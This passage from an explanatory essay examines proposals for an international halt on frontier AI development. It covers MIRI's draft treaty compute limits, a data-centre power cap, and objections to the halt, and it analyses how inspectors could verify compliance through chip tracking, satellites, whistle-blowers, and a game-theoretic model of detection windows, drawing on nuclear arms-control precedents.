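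The limits on training count the total number of arithmetical operations in a run:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of older models, above 10²³ | Banned |

The ban would apply to training runs smaller than those at the frontier in 2025. DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train R1, for example, and according to MIRI, developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations. The limit on further training is lower because nobody can recall published weights. People could keep using those models but couldn't make large changes to them.

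Within 120 days, each member would also have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small unmonitored cluster couldn't break the ban quickly. Ten such clusters working together could reach 10²⁴ in about ten weeks. The draft therefore counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster, and restricts research into training models across many sites.

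It also restricts research into better general training methods, more efficient AI chips and new ways to manufacture them. Members couldn't fund, teach or publish prohibited research, though they could still develop AI for purposes such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars. These research restrictions are probably the hardest part of the draft to accept, but without them the hardware limits would soon be useless. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the cluster limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to about half of one within three years to give the same protection. An H100 is only three to ten times as powerful as most consumer PC hardware, so within about five years the limit would cover ordinary home computers.

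Members would use both inducements and penalties on holdouts. A country that joined could buy chips, use the members' computing clusters for approved purposes and get help with the cost of inspections. A country that stayed out would lose access to new AI chips and the machines for making them. Members could also ban imports of its AI services to stop its companies from undercutting their own. The rules against helping with prohibited research would apply to members' citizens wherever they went. In its follow-up post, MIRI proposes that researchers who move abroad to continue such work should risk arrest, and that former AI developers should be offered paid positions in safer research.

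Under MIRI's proposed agreement, if a holdout tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans, then sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. They would have to explain publicly what they were attacking and why, and stop once the project had ended. They could also use these measures against other members and former members. A country would have to give a year's notice before leaving, and surrender or disable its larger clusters during that year. Finke's proposed clause would let a signatory resume after four months' notice, whereas MIRI's would prevent it from resuming at all.

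These measures could keep the coalition growing, but holdouts could also break it up. MIRI points out that members might secretly move research to countries outside the agreement, and that every holdout adds to the cost of monitoring. Companies in holdout countries could make large profits by continuing, and would lobby their governments to stay out. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, on which MIRI modelled much of its approach, has 191 members and still did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from getting nuclear weapons. Many people count four failures in more than half a century as a success for nuclear weapons, but a single failure would defeat a halt meant to prevent any intelligence explosion.

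### A cap on data-centre power

A much simpler proposal would limit electricity instead. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a 2026 post on the investor Albert Wenger's blog Continuations, suggests that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build. It argues that recursive self-improvement depends heavily on huge additions of capacity, so even a coarse limit would delay it significantly. Large data centres are easy to count because they are visible from space and give off a lot of heat. Governments would not have to decide which training methods are dangerous or what researchers may publish.

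But the cap would leave existing data centres alone. OpenAI used roughly half its compute to serve customers in 2025, so a company like it could double its research compute without using more power. It could also replace old chips with ones that do more work per unit of electricity. Suppose a leading company had 20% of the compute it needed, the cap stopped its power use from growing, and its chips became 30% more efficient each year. If its algorithms improved threefold a year, it would need 14 months, compared with eight without a cap.

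The delay could be much longer if algorithmic progress depends on growing compute, as in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. The arguments for a power cap and for relying on chip limits therefore both depend on this uncertain assumption. If a company can improve its algorithms quickly with the chips it already has, the cap slows an intelligence explosion but doesn't prevent one.

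A cap would be more useful as an addition to a halt. Companies might keep building data centres during a halt on training, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows that a developer whose compute grows during a pause passes later milestones faster than it would have without the pause. If compute doubled every six months, it would grow sixteenfold during a two-year halt. A limit on new data centres would reduce this surge. The MIRI draft addresses the same problem by letting the Executive Council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year.

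Continuations suggests inviting other nations to join and letting them build more gigawatt-scale data centres to serve their own populations. This might persuade them to join, but it would also increase the compute of the developers most likely to become holdouts. At the efficiency of OpenAI's data centres at the end of 2025, one gigawatt would power about 900,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of OpenAI's total at the time. The extra allowance would be safe only if those countries let inspectors check that nobody was using the chips for frontier research.

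### The objections to covering so much

A halt broad enough to pass the coverage test would give a few governments a great deal of power. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could amend the treaty without other members' consent, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. Governments would also keep track of AI researchers, and the draft estimates that the top companies employ about 5,000 of them. The draft acknowledges that governments could abuse these powers but argues that the alternative is worse, because the first aligned superintelligence might answer to between one and ten people. That is a good reply to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but a much weaker one to someone who doesn't, since governments would have the new powers either way. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026) recommends measures that would still make sense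 if automated AI research never arrived, and one of its criteria is to avoid regulators that are likely to concentrate power in a few companies.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends the milder controls in Plan A. An H100 costs about $40,000, so rules about such chips wouldn't affect anyone's phone or laptop, and people can't easily replace one with hundreds of cheaper chips. This defence holds only while dangerous AI needs specialised hardware. If algorithms keep improving, governments will eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, restrict research or let the halt fail. The MIRI draft would restrict research, partly to avoid monitoring home computers, but that means controlling what scientists may publish and teach.

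Plan A would give other countries less reason to object. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan aims to spread power across more companies and countries. Other countries would get data centres, access to the AI and a share of the wealth it creates, but little say over the rules. Alexander thinks their participation isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI. That may be true when the deal begins, but he also expects that university hardware may eventually be enough to train AI that once required a city-sized data centre. The deal would therefore depend more on these countries the longer it lasted, even though they had little say in it.

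A longer halt would also mean forgoing more benefits. The MIRI draft would let people keep using existing models, and its technical body could allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine. People would still lose whatever more capable general models might have discovered. Alexander adds that a long delay prolongs other dangers that AI might help reduce, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and concludes that a pause should last decades at most. These losses would also make the halt harder to enforce, because the more its members gave up, the more a holdout could earn by selling those benefits to them or to other buyers.

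Force is the most dangerous way to close the remaining gaps. The MIRI draft cites the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025 as precedents, and argues that making the threat of force explicit would strengthen deterrence. Countries that joined the treaty would promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression. A country outside it would have made no such promise, and striking the data centres of one with nuclear weapons could start the kind of war the treaty is partly meant to avoid. Governments could also act on bad intelligence or use the treaty as a pretext for an attack. The Executive Council would review each attack afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

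Whether that danger is worth accepting depends on how likely the holdout is to succeed and how bad success would be. The draft treats a single superintelligence built outside the agreement as comparable to a full-scale nuclear war, and on that view a considerable risk of a smaller war is acceptable to prevent it. A government that put the chance of disaster at 1% might prefer to let the halt fail. Potential holdouts would know this, and a threat that some members might not carry out would deter them less.

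## What inspectors would have to detect, and how soon

A country that joins a halt can still cheat, and the others have to find out while there is time to act. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Li Gan turns this into a timing condition. It applies to a secret advance, which is hidden capability work by a country that has agreed to halt:

*time to detect the advance + time to respond < time the cheater needs to catch up*

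Responding means restarting development while still ahead. A country that had broken up its research teams would restart slowly. A delay of almost eight months, like the American one in resuming atmospheric nuclear tests, would use up most of the time available in Gan's example.

That time also shrinks as the halt goes on. A follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up if it starts cheating on the first day, 8.6 months if it starts after a year, and 5.7 months if it starts after two. Neither country's AI improves while both comply, but both keep adding chips, so a secret programme that starts later has more compute. Inspectors who always took ten months to find a secret advance would find it before the follower caught up if the cheating began on the first day, but not if it began a year later.

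These figures assume that the cheater secretly runs its whole normal research programme, but a project small enough to hide would be slower. In Gan's model, research speed grows with the square root of compute, so a project with 1% of the country's chips would do research at a tenth of the normal speed. By the simple catch-up formula, it would need about 28 months instead of 12. Inspectors would therefore have more time to find small projects, which are the hardest to detect.

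### Finding the chips

Most inspection plans start with compute. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives several reasons, including that developers need a great deal of compute to train frontier AI and that work on this scale is detectable.

Two surveys from MIRI's Technical Governance Team cover most of the verification methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) mainly examines ways to check chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing banned research.

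| Method | What it can show | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and a chip registry | Who admits to having which chips, and where | Undeclared chips | Under a year |
| Counting chips on site, with cameras | Declared chips are still in place | What the chips are doing | Under a year for counts, up to two for guarded exits |
| Chips that report their location | Chips have not moved | Chips without the feature | Two to four years |
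| Satellite images | Large data centres | Small or disguised ones | Now |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Chips can't join a large training run | Small experiments | Soon, with slightly modified equipment |
| Re-running declared work | Chips did what their owner reported | Work missing from the report | Needs years of research |
| Interviews, auditors and code review | What known laboratories are working on | Unknown laboratories | Interviews now, automated review later |
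| Whistle-blowers and intelligence | Secret projects of any size | Projects whose staff stay loyal | Now |

Counting declared chips is the easiest part of inspection. Owners would register each chip's serial number, and inspectors would check that a random sample of the chips was present. If 1% of a site's chips were missing, a sample of about 300 would give inspectors a 95% chance of noticing, almost regardless of the site's size. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but says it takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous. Cameras and guarded exits would have to cover the time between visits.

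Inspectors could eventually locate chips by having them respond to signals from servers around the world. The delay in each response would show roughly how far the chip is from that server. A cheater who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its responses, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips are secure enough to resist a determined government.

New chips are easier to follow than old ones, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced kinds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that public research has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but has located the buildings that house only 15% of them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. A cluster near that limit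 could have more than half as much compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

Satellites would find a site that large unless its owner hid it very well. A data centre with about 10,000 H100-equivalents uses 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on a building its size. In a test, one program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. Smaller data centres have the same kind of cooling equipment as hospitals and supermarkets. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors couldn't completely rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if its owner were trying to hide it.

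Whether that is good enough depends on what the halt forbids. A site with 10,000 H100s could exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in a little over a day, so inspectors can't enforce that limit by satellite. But catching up with the frontier takes far more compute. China might be able to hide one per cent of the chips now inside the country, about 18,000 H100-equivalents, but by the calculation above, a project of that size would need over two years to catch up. If inspectors tracked all new chips, the hidden stock couldn't grow.

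Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as algorithms improve and dangerous work fits into smaller buildings, the search for hidden sites will fail before the tracking of new chips or the monitoring of declared sites does.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Most proposals for a halt let people keep using existing models, so inspectors would have to tell permitted work from forbidden work on the same machines. If a halt instead required owners to switch off every AI chip, inspectors would only have to check that the chips had no power.

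One way is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Inspectors could let groups of, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. A model could still answer users in text, but the connections would be too slow for ordinary large-scale training, in which all the chips constantly exchange updates. Inspectors would check the cables and switches without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most promising options if countries need inspections soon. However, it could also block permitted uses such as generating video, and a new training method that needs less communication might still work under the limit.

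A more thorough check is to repeat some of the work. The owner declares what its chips did, and a data centre that both countries trust re-runs a sample to see whether the results match. Inspectors then add up the chip-hours they have verified and assess whether the unverified hours could hide a violation. If limits are as low as those in the MIRI draft, the unverified share has to be tiny. If inspectors accounted for 95% of the working time of 10,000 H100s, the other 5% would equal 500 chips running continuously, which could exceed 10²⁴ operations in just over three weeks.

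*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checks. Three use hardware: security features inside chips, devices that record the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistle-blowing, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle verify compliance by itself, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. But until engineers do much more work on the hardware layers, a determined government could probably get around them.

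Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) similarly judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that countries can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about an agreement made in a hurry, because inspectors with enough access can often make up for missing technology. A country that wanted a halt next year would therefore have to accept inspectors and cameras inside its data centres.

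Inspectors would also have to watch how people use existing models, some of which may be able to do AI research. Companies already scan conversations for forbidden uses and could add AI research to the list. They would find it much harder to prove to a foreign inspector that the scanning covered every conversation and that nobody was disguising the work. Running a model also takes relatively few chips, so a secret site could run one without any scanning.

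### Watching researchers, and hearing from them

Experiments that improve algorithms can be too small to detect. Scher cites an estimate that fewer than eight H100s would have been enough to find about half of the innovations in two leading open-weight models. Testing whether an idea still works at large scale takes more compute, so it is easier to detect. If researchers then trained a model in a monitored data centre, inspectors could review the code for unfamiliar methods, but they would miss a project that also trained its models in secret.

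Checks on people could fill some of this gap. Only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the skills to advance the frontier, so inspectors could interview many of them. Auditors could work full-time inside the main laboratories, as American nuclear regulators have done in power stations since 1978. Laboratories could also register research plans in advance, though this would mostly prevent accidental violations, since a deliberate cheater wouldn't register. Making the research a crime would discourage most people. Scher informally guesses that total effort would fall to 1% to 10% of its previous level.

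Scher trusts whistle-blowers and intelligence agencies most to detect secret projects. Both are available now, and a whistle-blower can expose a project that satellites would miss. The American financial regulator pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, with asylum for the informant's family. But Baker and colleagues point out that nobody can say how well this would work, because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

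Whistle-blowers also choose when to come forward. The defector who exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme did so more than fifteen years after the treaty that banned it, and in Gan's example even fifteen months would be too late. If AI did most of the research, a secret project would need fewer people, so a whistle-blower would be less likely.

### How much detection is enough to deter cheating

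Inspectors can deter cheating even if they miss most of it, as in the earlier example of a joint halt. Gan adds a time limit and the cost of monitoring, in a game between a leader and a follower. These are one country's payoffs before it pays for monitoring:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The payoffs come from invented values for survival, control of the technology and the cost of development. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. With monitoring, the argument has three steps:

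1. A country that cheats without getting caught in time gets 3.2. If the other country catches it in time and restarts, both race and it gets 1.0. With a probability *d* of getting caught, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*d*, which is less than the 2.5 for complying once *d* is above 32%.
2. Inspectors have only the response window, *w* months, to find the secret advance. If they would make *m* findings a month on average, the chance of at least one in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). With a 12-month window, reaching 32% takes 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average.
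3. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*. A joint pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay for more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056 findings a month. At that rate, inspectors need 6.9 months to reach a 32% chance. If the window is any shorter, the countries won't pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating.

As the window shrinks, monitoring has to improve, and its cost uses up the gains from cooperating. The last column shows the value of the joint pause minus the cost of monitoring, compared with 1.0 for a race.

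| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of the pause after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

In the model, cooperation can be sustained until month 18.9. If the agreement also commits the follower to as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors verify it, the pause becomes safer and worth more to both countries, so cooperation lasts until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, when so little of the planned 36-month pause remains that the leader would restart before a cheater could catch up. If the cost doubles, no agreement can start. Cooperation ends at month 10.9 instead of 18.9 if there is a two-month delay in restarting development, or if compute doubles every three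 months instead of every six. A freeze on new chips would stop the window from shrinking in the model.

A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating because a country that cheats gains only 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught. But it offers poor protection if a government cheats anyway, because that government has a 68% chance of passing the frozen frontier before anyone responds. A government might cheat because it values winning more than Gan assumes or overestimates its ability to hide. Reducing that 68% to 10% would take six times as much monitoring from the start, which would cost each country 5.2, more than twice what the pause is worth.

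But a follower could pass the frozen frontier without setting off an intelligence explosion. In Gan's model, if the follower cheats from the first day and nobody notices for 36 months, the leader still restarts on schedule and is first to build AI that surpasses human scientists. A secret advance is worth 3.2 only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in a military confrontation.

The dates also assume a follower that relies heavily on copying. Parrack's compute figures implied less copying and a catch-up time of about seven months. That is almost exactly the shortest window that works in the game at the original cost of monitoring, so an agreement could barely begin. If monitoring cost half as much, the shortest workable window would be 3.5 months, and cooperation could probably last about a year.

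The threat to restart has to be believable too. In Gan's game, a country that catches its rival cheating prefers racing, with a payoff of 1.0, to waiting, with a payoff of 0.6. But a country that thinks a race would probably kill everyone might prefer to wait, and then the prospect of being caught wouldn't deter its rival. When Gan uses the model's own risks, with an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race, the threat isn't believable until six months of safety research have made racing less dangerous. The countries that fear AI most may therefore need to threaten something other than a restart, such as sanctions or the sabotage that the MIRI draft allows.

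### When inspection is itself a threat

The cost of monitoring in Gan's game covers resources such as staff and equipment, but not what a country loses by letting a rival look inside its data centres. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this loss is the main reason countries so seldom agree to limit weapons. Inspection has to reveal enough to show that a country is complying, but not so much that a rival could use the information to defeat it. If one side needs more inspection than the other can safely allow, no deal is possible, even if a deal would benefit both.

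Their clearest case is Iraq after the Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996, but kept obstructing inspectors. To confirm the suspension, inspectors had to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office that had hidden the weapons. That office also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he still had weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war.

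AI data centres could present a severe form of the same problem. The computers that inspectors need to examine may hold a country's best models and its military secrets. An inspector who copied a model's weights could wipe out the country's lead in a day. Inspection can also expose weakness. Britain opposed inspections in the early 1930s partly because they would have revealed its low stocks of war material, and China might not want the United States to know how few chips it has. Harack and colleagues call this trade-off "the central political challenge" for some AI agreements.

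The agreement in Gan's game ends much sooner if we add even a modest security risk. At the start of the pause, each country is 0.64 better off than in a race, net of monitoring. That margin falls to 0.30 by month 12 and 0.04 by month 18. If each country valued the secrets it might lose at 0.3, cooperation would end at about month 12 instead of month 18.9. At 0.7, the agreement would never begin. These numbers are invented, like the rest of the game, but they show that the margin is thinnest when inspectors need the most access.

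Inspections can sometimes be designed to reveal fewer secrets. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time to verify a ban on medium-range land-based missiles, then realised that it couldn't accept such inspections by the Soviets. The INF Treaty of 1987 used narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Similarly, inspectors could check that the links between AI chips are slow without seeing any code or model weights.

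A broader ban can also require less intrusive inspection. Coe and Vaynman note that between the world wars, the great powers could have made limits on mechanised armies easier to verify by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but this would have been very expensive. The equivalent for AI is switching off the chips, which would protect the secrets on them but also deprive everyone of existing models. A halt that lets companies keep serving customers would cost the economy less, but it is more dangerous for the countries under inspection because inspectors would have to be more intrusive.

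Another solution would be a neutral inspectorate that reported only whether each country was complying. Both sides would have to trust it to report violations and keep out spies, which is hard to assume after the inspections in Iraq.

### What nuclear inspectors detected, and when

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has a similar timing condition. It generally aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month. For low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing before it can be used in a weapon, it allows a year. For AI, the deadline would have to shorten as compute grew.

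IAEA inspectors keep accounts of declared nuclear material, visit sites, monitor them remotely, study satellite images and take environmental samples. An AI inspectorate could copy all of these methods except environmental sampling. Enriching uranium leaves traces that inspectors can find on surfaces long afterwards, but computation leaves no comparable trace on a chip.

Even with these advantages, nuclear inspectors have missed secret programmes. In the 1980s Iraq worked on nuclear weapons while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites. After the Gulf War, Iraq hid most of its biological programme for years, until Saddam's son-in-law defected. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned. American officials dated the tests back to 2008, seven years after the treaty's inspections ended. Most of these delays were longer than any window in Gan's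 example. Countries could tolerate them because their own nuclear deterrents still worked.

Inspectors may also not get to use their powers. The treaty banning chemical weapons lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member country at short notice, but Scher notes that no member has ever done so.

Every finding in Gan's game is true, so the game also leaves out the danger of false alarms. Suppose one country in ten cheats, and inspectors catch 32% of cheats in time but wrongly accuse 5% of honest countries. Only 42% of their accusations would then be correct. A government that restarted development after every accusation would usually do so while its rival was still observing the halt. Waiting for better evidence would reduce that risk but leave less time to respond.

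Countries have had more success with limits they could check from outside. Coe and Vaynman credit the warship treaties of the 1920s and 1930s partly to the fact that no country could build a battleship in secret. They credit the first American–Soviet limits on strategic missiles to spy satellites that could count fixed silos. Large data centres are the nearest equivalent in AI, so the proposed cap on new ones would probably be the easiest limit to verify, though it would not restrict existing chips.
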